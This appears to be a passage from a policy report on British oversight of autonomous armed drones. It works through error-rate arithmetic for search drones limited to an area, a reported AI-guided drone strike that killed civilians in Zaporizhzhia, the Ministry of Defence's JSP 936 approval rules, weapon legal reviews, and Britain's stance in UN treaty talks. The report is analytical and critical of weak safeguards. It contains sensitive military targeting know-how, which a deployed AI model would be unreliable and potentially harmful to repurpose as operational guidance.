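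An area limit also depends on accurate navigation, which jamming makes harder. If a drone's estimate of its position were wrong by 500 metres to the east, a quarter of the ground it searched would lie outside the 2 km box the commander approved. The commander could leave a 500-metre margin on every side, but the drone would then have only a 1 km box to search. Drones can also navigate by comparing the ground with stored images, which works best where the landscape has distinctive features.

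### What a smaller box achieves

The larger the area a drone searches, the more civilian vehicles it is likely to mistake for targets. Suppose every square kilometre contains two civilian vehicles and the software mistakes 0.5% of them for targets. In a box 10 km by 10 km, the drone scans 200 civilian vehicles and makes one mistake on average (200 × 0.005). In a box 2 km by 2 km, a drone with the same software scans eight and makes 0.04 mistakes on average, or one in every 25 flights.

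The risk of a wrong strike also depends on whether the real target is there. The figures below are for a drone that always recognises a real tank, comes across vehicles in random order, attacks the first one it identifies as a target, and makes mistakes that are independent of each other.

| | 10 km by 10 km | 2 km by 2 km |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian vehicles seen | 200 | 8 |
| Expected mistakes if the drone sees them all | 1 | 0.04 |
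| Chance of attacking a civilian vehicle if one tank is present | 37% | 2% |
| Chance of attacking a civilian vehicle if the tank has left | 63% | 4% |

In both boxes, the risk nearly doubles when the tank has gone, because the drone keeps searching until it finds something that matches. So a commander who doubts the target is still there has a strong reason to set a short time limit.

A small box also has a military drawback, because a moving target can leave it quickly. A tank driving at 40 km an hour can cross 2 km in three minutes, so the commander needs either recent and precise information or a stationary target, such as a parked launcher. Forces will want larger boxes when they know only roughly where the enemy is, which is also when the drone is most likely to hit the wrong vehicle.

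### What the sum leaves out

Real traffic bunches up on roads, at junctions and around markets. A 2 km box around a busy crossroads could easily contain 200 vehicles, which would bring the expected number of mistakes back up to one. Military vehicles use roads too, so a commander cannot always avoid the traffic by drawing the box elsewhere.

Because traffic moves, a longer search also puts more vehicles at risk of being mistaken for targets. If the eight vehicles in the small box leave every ten minutes and eight others replace them, a drone that searches for an hour scans 48, and the expected number of mistakes rises from 0.04 to 0.24. A small box therefore loses much of its value unless the drone's search time is also limited.

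The 0.5% error rate is only as reliable as the tests behind it. Scaleout accepts that arctic conditions, camouflage and unfamiliar types of target can make detection worse. If fog raised the error rate to 5%, the expected number of mistakes in the small box would be 0.4. Headquarters would not learn of the change while the drone was out of contact.

The calculation also counts every strike on a real tank as a success. Its errors would not include a strike on a tank unit whose soldiers had given up, which is Earl Attlee's example, or on a tank with a family sheltering beside it. Either attack could be unlawful even though the software had identified the target correctly, so a lower error rate would not prevent such attacks.

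The risk of a mistake also grows with the number of drones. If 100 drones each search a different small box, the expected number of mistakes is four, even though each flight looks safe on its own. The mistakes may not be independent. Suppose one in every 200 civilian vehicles is a milk tanker, and the software always mistakes milk tankers for military fuel lorries. The average error rate is still 0.5%, but every drone that sees a milk tanker will attack it.

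Because of such shared errors, requiring two drones to agree before either attacked would add little protection if they ran identical software. Both would mistake the milk tanker for a target. If their errors were independent, both would misidentify the same vehicle only once in 40,000 times (0.005 × 0.005). To get much benefit from a second check, commanders would need a different kind of sensor or separately trained software.

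Sharing what drones learn could spread mistakes. Scaleout proposes that each ground station train the software on its own data and send the changes to a common version, which then goes out to all the other stations. If one battalion meets a new kind of camouflage, every unit can soon recognise it. But if the battalion has wrongly labelled milk tankers as fuel lorries, that error could spread too.

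Swarms were the main focus of this year's Army Warfighting Experiment, according to the British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026). The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) reports that on Salisbury Plain, soldiers from Australia, Britain and the United States programmed drones that were "autonomously picking out targets among woodlands". Picking out a target does not have to lead to an attack. In FFI's *The Army has received its first swarm drones*, a developer of Norway's new swarm imagines it finding every enemy target in an area while the operator decides what happens next. That would require a working link between the swarm and the operator, and if jamming cut the link, the operator would receive no targets to decide on.

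### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

A Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators had sent the drone to the station and left its software to pick out the propane tanks. The drone hit a wall on the way and scattered fragments over the area, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026).

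Meduza recounts that Ukrainian investigators had several reasons to think nobody was steering the drones. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals. The investigators also found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, from the same family of computers as the one in Scaleout's drone. It was not encrypted, so they could examine its terrain images and the code for the types of object the drone was meant to attack.

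This evidence comes from one side in the war. The New York Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three, though its reporters photographed the computers in two others. According to The Insider, Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the hardware was its own but could not confirm what the software did. Still, the missing antennas are consistent with the radio silence, and a remotely piloted drone would be hard to fly without an antenna or a cable.

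*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) uses the term "fully autonomous", which British ministers also use for weapons they promise not to develop. Cole and Wilkinson go further and describe the case as reportedly the first in Ukraine in which a weapon with "no human involvement" killed civilians. People chose the petrol station and the kind of object to attack, so that description is not quite right. These choices are operational parameters, which British policy accepts as a possible form of control.

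The Russian operators had set narrower limits than many commanders would, and three civilians still died. Limits can confine an attack to one place, but they do not make it lawful to attack that place. British forces would have to judge whether the attack was lawful before launching such a drone, and a petrol station in a city would be a very difficult case.

The deaths are weaker evidence about target recognition, because the drone crashed before it reached the tanks. A pilot with a video feed might have noticed people nearby and turned away, but operators willing to attack a petrol station might not have.

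### How close to the attack the judgement must come

Supporters of advance limits argue that a commander who chooses the weapon, the place, the time and the type of target has already decided to use force, and that the drone only carries out that decision. Gunners cannot recall a shell either, and a cruise missile may fly for an hour after launch. The Ministry of Defence accepts much of this argument in its 2022 policy, and the Dstl scientists also accept much of it.

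Opponents reply that the legal tests depend on facts at the time and place of the strike. Nobody can judge likely civilian harm without some idea of who is there, or call off a drone that is out of contact. They argue that general permission from headquarters cannot replace a judgement about a specific target and its surroundings.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as an attack. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which could mean the whole mission or each strike within it. If the launch begins a single attack, the commander has judged it at the right time, but if every strike is a separate attack, nobody has judged any of them individually.

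The comparison with a cruise missile is helpful up to a point. The missile's planners have examined the building it will hit, though their information may be out of date by the time it arrives, whereas the commander of a search drone has no particular target to examine. A shell is in the air for a minute or so, so the facts have little time to change.

Whether limits set before launch are enough seems to depend more on how long the relevant facts will stay true than on the hours between launch and strike. A radar on a fenced hilltop with no houses nearby will probably still be a lawful target in an hour. A tank in a village that civilians have left may remain a lawful target for 20 minutes, if someone has checked the village recently. A lorry outside a market may stop being a lawful target within seconds, when a crowd walks past. Limits set before launch can be enough for the radar and possibly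 for the tank, but not for the lorry.

This test would require commanders to give a reason for believing that the facts will stay true throughout the weapon's flight, and to shorten the flight if they cannot. It supports the government's position for strikes in remote areas and its critics' position for strikes in towns. Live approval would still not guarantee safety, since people approved targets in the campaign that hit the school in Minab.

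### What British policy leaves open

Britain's 2022 policy does not settle whether a search drone beyond radio contact has enough human involvement. The Ministry of Defence says human involvement "could mean" limits set in advance, but it does not promise that such limits will always be enough. The policy does not mention jamming or lost links.

Either side could quote the policy's principle of responsibility, which requires human judgement over a system's outcomes but does not specify when someone must exercise it. A commander might claim to have judged the outcomes by drawing the box. A critic could answer that the outcome is a strike on a particular vehicle that the commander never saw.

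The factors that Britain gave the UN in 2024 do not resolve the question either. The policy as written would probably allow a drone that hunts radars in an empty desert, but not one that hunts lorries in a crowded town. In a war with Russia, Britain may most want a drone that hunts armoured vehicles across farmland with villages in it. That case falls between the other two, and officials would have to decide it themselves.

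The forces may have secret orders that cover such weapons, and the government has a fair reason not to publish every setting. If Russia learned that British drones broke off their attacks when they lost contact, it would have more reason to jam them. But the ministry could publish who can authorise a drone to keep attacking after it loses contact, and what that person must first establish about civilians in the area.

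## Whether the Ministry of Defence's internal checks can enforce the policy

The policy on human involvement does not say whether a drone may keep attacking after it loses contact, so someone in the Ministry of Defence has to decide. Because the policy sets no minimum level of human involvement, how strict it is in practice depends on the officials who apply it and the people who check their work. The checks are the ministry's internal rules on AI, called JSP 936, and legal reviews of new weapons. Until recently, they also included an outside ethics panel. Outsiders can read most of the rules but rarely see the results of the checks.

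### Whom JSP 936 binds

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or JSP 936, binds all the ministry's staff at every stage of a system's life, from early research to disposal. It covers project teams, policy makers, trials units and the soldiers who use the equipment. Staff must also hold AI from outside companies to the same standard as AI they develop themselves.

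The rules distinguish between what staff "must" do, which is compulsory, and what they "should" do, which is recommended. For example, a team must state where people are involved in a system's use, but a large project only "should" have an ethics manager and an independent ethics check. The manager can be someone who already has another job on the project.

JSP 936 applies to software that recognises objects in surveillance images, controls autonomous machines or helps staff choose a course of action, so it covers armed drones and the Digital Targeting Web. It excludes search engines, predictive text and low-risk office tools. A simple radar-hunting drone like the Harpy, which uses no AI, might also fall outside it. The 2022 policy on human involvement would still apply, but the legal review would be the main remaining check.

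Each part of defence has a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 organisations that have appointed one, from the Army to the Oil and Pipeline Agency. These officers must make sure their organisations have proper checks on AI projects, but they do not test or certify anything themselves. The ministry calls the role "strategic and facilitative". The Army's officer, for example, is responsible for how the Army checks its AI projects, and other people judge whether a particular drone is under enough control.

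### What a project team must do

For an armed drone, the main compulsory steps are roughly these:

1. The team takes legal advice and assesses the ethical risks at the outset.
2. It identifies everyone the drone could affect, including the targets of military action, and assesses the effects on each group. If the drone has several modes or levels of autonomy, the team does this for every one.
3. It analyses which tasks the software will perform and which a person will perform, to ensure that people remain accountable for the drone's effects and in control of them.
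4. It states where human involvement takes place, and who is responsible, in each situation in which the forces have agreed to use the drone.
5. It defines the conditions the AI is designed for, sets performance targets and puts bounds on the drone's behaviour, which may be limits of place, time or function.
6. It tests the AI within those conditions, at their edges and beyond them.
7. Once the drone is in service, staff monitor it and withdraw it if it behaves unacceptably.

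These rules are much more demanding than the short 2022 policy. The team must analyse every mode of a weapon, including any autonomous one, which partly addresses Enemark's worry about weapons that an operator can make autonomous by flicking a switch. The required limits on a weapon's behaviour are also close to the minimum that campaigners want. But the rules contain no figures, so a team could comply by confining a drone to an area 2 km wide or 200 km wide.

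The written statement of where people are involved matters most for enforcing the policy, but JSP 936 does not require anyone to publish it. The statement would show, for instance, whether the ministry regards setting a search area before launch as enough human involvement for a drone that finds and attacks lorries.

The ministry also declines to list acceptable and unacceptable systems, because it thinks compliance depends on how a system works rather than what it does. It accepts that some ideas may be impossible to deliver ethically, but considers it "much more likely" that a team could find a way. Officials therefore start by assuming that they can make a weapon acceptable, though the rules forbid them to use AI if they cannot reduce uncertainty about its behaviour to a tolerable level.

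### Who approves the riskiest projects

Each use of AI receives one of five ethical risk ratings, based on how likely harm is and how bad it would be. The rating determines who has to approve that use.

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A body that oversees all of defence, such as the committee that approves investments |
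| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, which may delegate the decision further |

Teams rate the risk that would remain if their safeguards worked as intended. Suppose a drone's software proposes a wrong target once in every 25 flights, and the team expects operators to catch nine out of ten of these mistakes. The remaining risk is one wrong strike in 250 flights. If tired operators caught only half, it would be one in 50. The team would have rated the risk too low, and someone too junior might have approved the project. The rating depends on the team's assumption about how well people will control the weapon, which is what a senior official most needs to question.

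JSP 936 gives special attention to "AI in kinetic effects", meaning AI used in physical attacks. Teams must refer such projects to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, the ministry's AI policy team, if the ethical risk is high enough for the department's leaders to take responsibility for it, though the wording could also mean that teams must refer every such project. Neither reading requires a minister to approve every armed drone that can choose its own targets.

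The ministry has also given several of these duties to the second permanent secretary, who approves the riskiest projects and receives each organisation's annual statement on AI ethics. According to the ministry, the holder of that post also chaired the ethics panel. One person who knows all the projects may spot problems that others miss, but would also be reviewing a system that depends on their own approvals.

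### Exceptions and unfinished parts

JSP 936's cover note says the rules are in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the tools teams need are still in development. A team that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply. Teams may adapt requirements that their AI cannot meet, as long as they assess and manage the extra risk. Older AI has to comply only as far as possible.

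Some flexibility is reasonable, because a rule requiring a full explanation of every answer would ban most modern image recognition. But a team in a hurry can use the same provision to avoid a requirement that is merely inconvenient, and the public would not find out.

The public cannot examine the method for rating risks either, because it is in the second part of JSP 936. *Supporting Resources*, a page for users of a set of AI ethics cards, says that this part is unavailable to the general public but that this may change.

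The UK Government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* gives Taskforce RAID exemptions from "standard financial and procedural controls". These may cover only budgets and purchasing, and nothing in the announcement suggests that the unit can ignore JSP 936. But ethical approvals for major projects may go through the same committee that approves investments, so ministers should make clear that the exemptions do not cover ethical approvals.

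The responsible officers' first public report, from October 2025, describes the whole system as being at a "formative stage". All the organisations identified a shortage of suitably qualified people as their biggest challenge, though over half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The ministry deserves some credit for admitting these weaknesses, but the report contains no count of AI systems, no breakdown by risk rating and no example of a project being stopped. It ends by promising to act on "the report's recommendations", but the published version does not list them.

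Other researchers have found similar difficulties. In *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, Cockburn and Farrow (2026) examined JSP 936's requirements to identify practical problems in applying them. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* concludes that none of Britain's recent purchasing reforms yet creates a process that can deliver AI safely and responsibly at the speed the forces need. The think tank wants officials with enough skill to question suppliers, and contracts that secure data and continued testing throughout a system's life. Without these, a project team might complete all the forms and still depend on the manufacturer's claims.

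### What the military lawyers can stop

The legal review is older than JSP 936 and has a firmer basis, because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires Britain to carry it out. Buchan (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that Article 36 is one of the few rules of humanitarian law that apply in peacetime.

The Ministry of Defence assigns legal reviews of new weapons to a small team that includes a lawyer from each service. These lawyers normally stay for three years. The team is outside the Army, Navy and RAF chains of command, so an admiral who wants a new missile has no authority over the lawyer reviewing it, but the lawyers still work for the ministry buying the weapon.

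A lawyer follows each new technology from early on and sends a draft review to the procurement team, mainly to confirm that the lawyer has understood the equipment. If equipment such as an ordinary radio needs no review, the team records that decision too. Britain carries out its own review even if an ally has already approved the weapon, which will matter if it buys drones from American companies.

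These lawyers see test results and can attach limits to a weapon's use, so they can protect civilians in ways that a policy official may not. But they assess whether the weapon is lawful, not whether it has "context-appropriate" human involvement. A search drone could pass their review if they concluded that it could lawfully attack tanks in an empty desert, but someone else would have to decide whether it satisfied the policy.

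It is also unclear how the lawyers review software that changes often. In the UK Government's *Status of the Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 1949* (2026), officials told the UN in May that Britain "will adapt" its reviews to AI and cited a promise from 2024, but they did not describe any adaptation. The ministry is also still revising its manual on the law of armed conflict.

### A review that never took place

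The ministry does not normally publish weapon reviews because they contain classified information about how weapons perform. It wrote in 2016 that national security would always limit any move towards openness.

More than a decade ago, Nick Harvey, then armed forces minister, told MPs that a review had found depleted uranium weapons acceptable under the Geneva Conventions, but nobody had carried out the review. According to the campaign group Article 36, which cites the Guardian, Harvey apologised for a mistake he had made in good faith and ordered officials to carry one out.

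In July 2012 the government told MPs the result, which was that British forces could lawfully use Charm-3, their only depleted uranium round, in an international armed conflict (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 12th July 2012*, 2012). The government also explained why they needed it and said they would probably use it only in tank battles.

Harvey's mistake shows that a minister can sincerely assure Parliament that a check took place when it did not. It does not show that the ministry skips reviews today. He also told MPs that every weapon to enter service since 1999 had been reviewed, and that more than 1,800 older weapons and systems had not needed a review. The later statement also weakens the argument for complete secrecy, since ministers gave the outcome for a weapon still in service without publishing the review.

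### The rise and end of the ethics panel

The ministry created its AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021 so that experts could advise and challenge it. Drone Wars UK's *Military AI* (2023) says that the panel first met that March, with the ministry's top civil servant as chair, and was supposed to be a "permanent and ongoing source of scrutiny" that met every quarter. By the end of 2025 it had met 11 times, not the 20 that a quarterly schedule would have required.

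The panel could not approve or stop anything, and it was not a formal part of the ministry's management. Officials did show it some real cases as well as abstract principles. At a meeting in May 2024 that included presentations from the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency, they asked its members for advice on putting JSP 936 into practice but did not want comments on the text at that point, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024).

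The Ministry of Defence's AI ethics advisory panel held its last known meeting on 3 December 2025. The meeting lasted an hour and a half and was the first since February. The ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) list members from universities and industry, including Richard Moyes of Article 36 and a senior engineer from BAE Systems. At that point, nobody had yet confirmed who would chair the panel in future.

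The members suggested that an updated policy should also address the ethical risks of *not* using AI. But they wanted the ministry to give people real ways to disagree with a machine, and they complained that the Strategic Defence Review had paid too little attention to Britain's responsibility for shaping law and norms on military AI.

They also heard from Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who argued that wrong information from targeting software causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. In the discussion, members warned that AI used long before a strike can have an "invisible" influence on the decision to strike. One suggestion was to track each point at which AI informed a smaller decision and how someone had checked it. That would suit the Digital Targeting Web, where an officer may approve a target that several programs have already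 sorted, labelled and ranked.

The panel's members asked to meet more often, and officials agreed to plan regular meetings. Drone Wars UK later reported that the ministry had instead replaced the panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group. There is no public sign that the new group had met by November 2026. The ministry had referred in 2025 to an "AI Expert Group" of people from industry and universities, but it is unclear whether this is the same body.

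Drone Wars UK's remark that the Ministry of Defence apparently preferred experts to ethics is a little unfair, since the old panel's members were experts and the new group may discuss ethics too. Still, the minutes were one of the few places where the public could read about questions officials had not yet settled. Losing them matters more now because *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), which the ministry published in June, promised to develop the legal and ethical framework for AI. The old panel helped write the 2022 principles, but the new framework may have had no comparable outside advice.

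### The ministry's case for secrecy and built-in checks

The ministry has a good reason to keep much of this secret. If an enemy knew the conditions in which a drone's software fails, it could create them. Luke Pollard made a broad version of this argument in February 2026, when an MP asked about a project that uses AI in cyber defence. He replied that the ministry does not routinely comment in detail on AI projects because doing so could reveal sensitive information about current or future systems (Parallel Parliament, *Electronic Warfare*, 2026).

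The ministry also thinks checks work best inside each project. It argues that AI is no longer experimental and that staff should manage it like other technology, adapting existing safety and legal processes to cover it. It wants staff to escalate serious risks and deal with others at the "lowest appropriate level", so that safeguards do not slow development more than necessary.

Much of this argument is sound. Design may affect human control more than any other stage, as the Dstl scientists suggest, and an outside professor may not hear about a design choice until two years after it is made. A panel that meets for 90 minutes cannot examine a weapon's training data. Outside advisers may also make a department look respectable without changing what it does.

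The ministry could leave the daily checks to project teams and have a few outsiders with security clearance pick some projects each year and read the files. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee already sees secret material about the intelligence agencies, so independent scrutiny does not require publication.

Secrecy is also much easier to justify for some facts than for others. Publishing the range at which a drone can recognise a tank would help Russia, but the ministry keeps back figures that would not, such as how many weapon reviews its lawyers completed last year and how many AI projects were rated "severe". *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026) names secrecy, reliance on contractors and weak safeguards as reasons for concern about human control. The public cannot tell how weak the safeguards are, partly because the ministry withholds these figures.

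### Learning from civilian harm

Internal checks can improve only if staff find out when a weapon has hit the wrong people. JSP 936 requires staff to monitor how AI performs in use and to provide "clearly signposted avenues for redress" where the AI may affect people's wellbeing. JSP 936 refers to unpublished internal policy for the details, so it is hard to know how a family abroad would seek redress.

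The ministry's investigation of strikes may be weak, given the shortcomings on civilian harm that Tollast and colleagues mention. If nobody investigates a strike properly, the drone's record will look better than it is, and the next risk assessment will start from an error rate that is too low. The responsible officers' report would not correct this, because it covers how well organisations manage AI but not the wider effects of using it.

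Britain co-chairs a group of states that discusses how to reduce and respond to civilian harm, and it hosted the group's sixth meeting in January 2026. This suggests real interest in the subject, but it does not show how British forces investigate their own strikes.

The American attack on the school in Minab suggests that a useful check would establish who is responsible for verifying that intelligence is up to date. Drone Wars UK quotes officials who told Bloomberg that some staff had expected the Maven targeting system to flag out-of-date intelligence. People familiar with the contracts said the government was mainly responsible for the quality of that information. Each side could have thought the other was checking. Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind each target. British teams must tell operators what conditions an AI system is designed for, which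 might prevent a similar misunderstanding if operators have time to absorb the information.

### One armed drone's route through the checks

In a hypothetical case, the Army wants a drone that searches for armoured vehicles and normally needs an operator's approval to fire. The drone also has a second mode, for use when the enemy is jamming its link, in which it attacks without that approval inside an area that a commander has set.

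The team rates the second mode as "major" instead of "severe" because it thinks the box will protect civilians. A defence-wide committee can then approve that mode without having to refer the decision to the second permanent secretary or a minister. The table covers the whole project, from the first idea to the Army's yearly report.

| Stage | What happens inside the ministry | What an outsider could see |
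|---|---|---|
| First idea | The team assesses the ethical risks | Nothing |
| Early funding | Military lawyers carry out a first review | Perhaps a name and a budget in a spending plan |
| Risk rating | The team chooses "major", and the committee approves | Nothing |
| Design | Engineers add the second mode, and the team records where people are involved in each mode | Perhaps a press release that promises human involvement in general terms |
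| Testing | Testers measure how often the software is wrong | Perhaps an announcement of a successful trial |
| Purchase | Officials choose a supplier, and the lawyers review the drone again | The company's name and possibly the price |
| Entry into service | The lawyers carry out a final review, and the Army accepts the remaining risk | An announcement that troops have the drone |
| Software update | Officials decide whether the change needs another review | Nothing |
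| Use | A commander turns on the second mode | Wreckage, witnesses or video, if something goes wrong |
| Yearly report | The Army sends the second permanent secretary a statement on its AI | A general summary, if the ministry publishes one |

An outsider might therefore learn that the Army had bought the drone, and later that it had killed someone. They would not see the risk rating or the decision to include a second mode, though these would do most to determine how much control people had. The committee might still decide well, for example by demanding a smaller box or rejecting the second mode, but the public would not hear about that either, so the ministry would get no credit.

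### What Parliament can verify

The ministry says in JSP 936 that its risk reviews provide assurance to ministers "and thereby to Parliament". MPs and peers therefore rely on ministers' word, as they did when Harvey told them about a review that had not taken place.

MPs can check some things for themselves. They can read the policy and JSP 936, compare ministers' answers, question officials and see the total planned spending on AI, which the Lords committee had asked for. But the answers they get are often general. When an MP asked in January 2026 about the American military's adoption of the Grok chatbot, Pollard cited JSP 936 among Britain's own safeguards, as Parallel Parliament records. In July General Sir Richard Barrons, one of the leaders of the Strategic Defence Review, told the Commons Defence Committee that the Digital Targeting Web would rank targets and assign them to weapons,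 "supervised by clever people". An MP could not learn from either answer how many targets one of those people will have to judge in an hour.

Parliament's inquiries have also focused on other matters. The Defence Committee's report on AI has chapters on industry, procurement, data, skills and allies, but none on human control of weapons.

Freedom of information requests have not supplied the missing information. Drone Wars UK has compiled a list of 26 military AI programmes, but the ministry refused to give it or the national media any details of three RAF projects called Deep Thought, Omnia and Organon. It is unclear from the names whether the projects are related to weapons.

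Another request concerned the use of AI in policy documents. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. This is weak evidence about armed drones, which go through far stricter checks than policy documents. But the practice fits the ministry's general preference for local responsibility, and it may make it harder for central staff to spot the same mistake in several places.

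MPs could learn much more than they do now without seeing secret test results. Each year the ministry could publish how many weapon reviews it completed, how many led to restrictions on use, how many AI projects received each risk rating and how many went to a minister. For each new autonomous weapon, it could confirm that a review took place and state whether the weapon may attack without a person approving the target. Until it does so, if an MP asks whether a drone has appropriate human involvement, a minister can reply that officials have judged that it does, and the MP cannot find out how they reached that judgement.

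## Whether Britain should support a treaty, and what it has done in the UN talks

A treaty could set a minimum level of human control that neither ministers nor officials could lower for a particular weapon. For more than a decade, Britain has taken part in the UN talks that might produce one. It has always said the talks are the right place to discuss autonomous weapons, but it has not joined the growing group of states that want to negotiate binding rules there.

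### Talks that need everyone's agreement

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework to which states add protocols on particular weapons, such as the ban on blinding lasers. A protocol binds only the states that accept it. But the parties adopt new protocols by consensus, so a state that does not intend to accept a protocol can still stop the others from adopting it.

The United Kingdom told the UN in 2024 that this consensus rule is "crucial". It said any new rules must apply to every country likely to develop these weapons, so those countries must take part in negotiating them. A treaty without Russia, China and the United States would not cover many of the most likely users.

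The rule also makes agreement rare. According to the Guardian, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. The closest it has come is a 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded munitions. Britain ratified that protocol only in November 2024, according to the United Kingdom's *Working paper* (2025).

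In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a voluntary declaration, so the experts could discuss what the rules should be without settling whether they would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years, under a Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch.

### What Britain has proposed

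Britain opposed a ban in 2015, when the Foreign Office told the Guardian that it saw no need for one because humanitarian law already regulated these weapons sufficiently. But Britain was not always among the most resistant states. UNA-UK lists five countries that strongly opposed work on any new measure, even a political declaration, at one early round of talks: Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States.

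In 2019 Britain and the other parties agreed on 11 guiding principles. These affirmed that the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, as Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* explains. Britain also submitted papers in 2018 and 2020 on controlling a weapon throughout its life, an idea now central to its policy.

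In 2022 Britain proposed that the experts write an authoritative statement of how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, with examples of good practice. It also put forward a list of principles and good practices with the United States and other allies. A year later it joined the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea in proposing a set of draft articles. These looked more like a treaty, and would have ruled out weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, designed to attack civilians, or otherwise impossible to use lawfully.

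| Year | Proposal or decision | What it would prohibit | Would it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Guiding principles, agreed by all parties | Nothing new | No |
| 2022 | British proposal for a statement of existing law and good practice | Nothing new | No |
| 2022 | Principles and good practices, with allies | Nothing new | No |
| 2023 | Draft articles, with allies | Weapons that existing law already forbids | Not by themselves |
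| 2024 | Submission to the UN secretary-general | Nothing new, though Britain says no state should have "fully autonomous" weapons | No |

Britain has thus moved from opposing a ban to drafting prohibitions, but only ones that it thinks the law already contains, which is consistent with its view that the law has no gap. The draft articles could still have been useful, because states that agree on a general rule often disagree about what it means for a particular weapon. Britain wanted the experts to go on to technical standards and practical examples, which would have helped more than another statement that the law applies.

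### Votes in New York

The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, passed resolutions on autonomous weapons in December 2023, 2024 and 2025. Britain voted for all three. None of the resolutions bans anything or legally binds states.

The 2023 resolution asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views, and Britain wrote its 2024 submission in response. The next resolution led to consultations in New York in May 2025. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes that year's discussions as expanding from Geneva to New York.

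Britain did not want the talks to expand much further. In May 2025 it helped lead a joint statement that called the CCW the world's "best chance" of an outcome. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* argues that the statement's real purpose was to stop states from pursuing the subject outside Geneva. Britain may have had that aim, but it may also have sincerely believed that a process without the main military powers would achieve little.

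The third resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), is harder to reconcile with Britain's conduct in Geneva. It called on CCW parties to finish the experts' draft "with a view to future negotiation", according to the international campaign Stop Killer Robots (2025). Britain voted for that wording within three months of declining to join 42 states that had said they were ready to negotiate. The two decisions do not strictly contradict each other, since "future" negotiation can be a long way off.

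### Staying out of the calls to negotiate

Brazil read out the 42 states' statement in September 2025. It described the experts' draft as a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument, but did not commit anyone to a particular treaty. France, Germany and 12 other NATO members supported the statement, so NATO membership does not explain Britain's absence.

In its working paper two months later, Britain also praised the draft, but as a basis for "further discussions and deliberations". Deliberations, unlike negotiations, need not produce a text that states could sign. Britain also said that the talks had improved markedly and that it was ready to work "constructively and proactively".

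Article 36 contrasts this caution with the speech Keir Starmer gave to the UN as prime minister in September 2024. Starmer warned that AI was being "deployed for military use without agreed rules" and promised that Britain would lead again. When MPs or peers asked the next month whether ministers supported a treaty, a defence minister referred them to the experts' work.

The campaigners' word "mute" is fair only about Britain's response to the calls for negotiation. Britain was active in shaping the experts' text, whatever it thought should happen to the text afterwards. It was one of 26 countries that spoke five or more times in the experts' formal meetings in March 2026, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

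Support for negotiating grew quickly. By September 2026, 76 states backed it, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. On 22 October, a group of 50 states led by Ireland issued a statement proposing three sessions in 2027, totalling 25 days, to end with a draft protocol. Britain did not back that statement either, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), another summary of the Guardian's reporting.

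Joining formal negotiations would have carried little direct risk for Britain, because the CCW works by consensus and Britain could still have blocked any text it disliked. Its officials may have feared the political consequences. Once formal negotiations begin, a state that blocks the result attracts more criticism, and if the negotiations fail, the majority has a better reason to write a treaty in another forum, where Britain would have no veto.

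### The draft text beside British policy

The most detailed public draft is the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which shows what the experts had provisionally agreed by 18 December 2025. It would forbid using autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, or whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires. It would also forbid using any autonomous weapon to attack civilians, which is already illegal with any weapon.

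The draft's central sentence on human control requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Britain also uses the term "context-appropriate", but applies it to human involvement, which is less demanding than judgement and control. A person can be involved in an attack by switching on a drone, but exercising judgement requires considering whether the attack is lawful.

| Subject | British policy | Draft of December 2025 |
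|---|---|---|
| Human role | Context-appropriate involvement, which must result in meaningful control | Context-appropriate judgement and control |
| Target type, time, area and number of strikes | Limits are one possible form of control, and JSP 936 requires some bounds on behaviour | States should restrict the scale of the operation, including all four |
| Changes after launch | No specific public rule | The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a person |
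| Stopping the weapon | No general public requirement | It should be possible to switch it off, or it should disable or destroy itself |
| Software updates | Another legal review after "material changes" | A review if changes significantly affect targeting or the expected effects |
| Approval of each strike | Not required | Not required |

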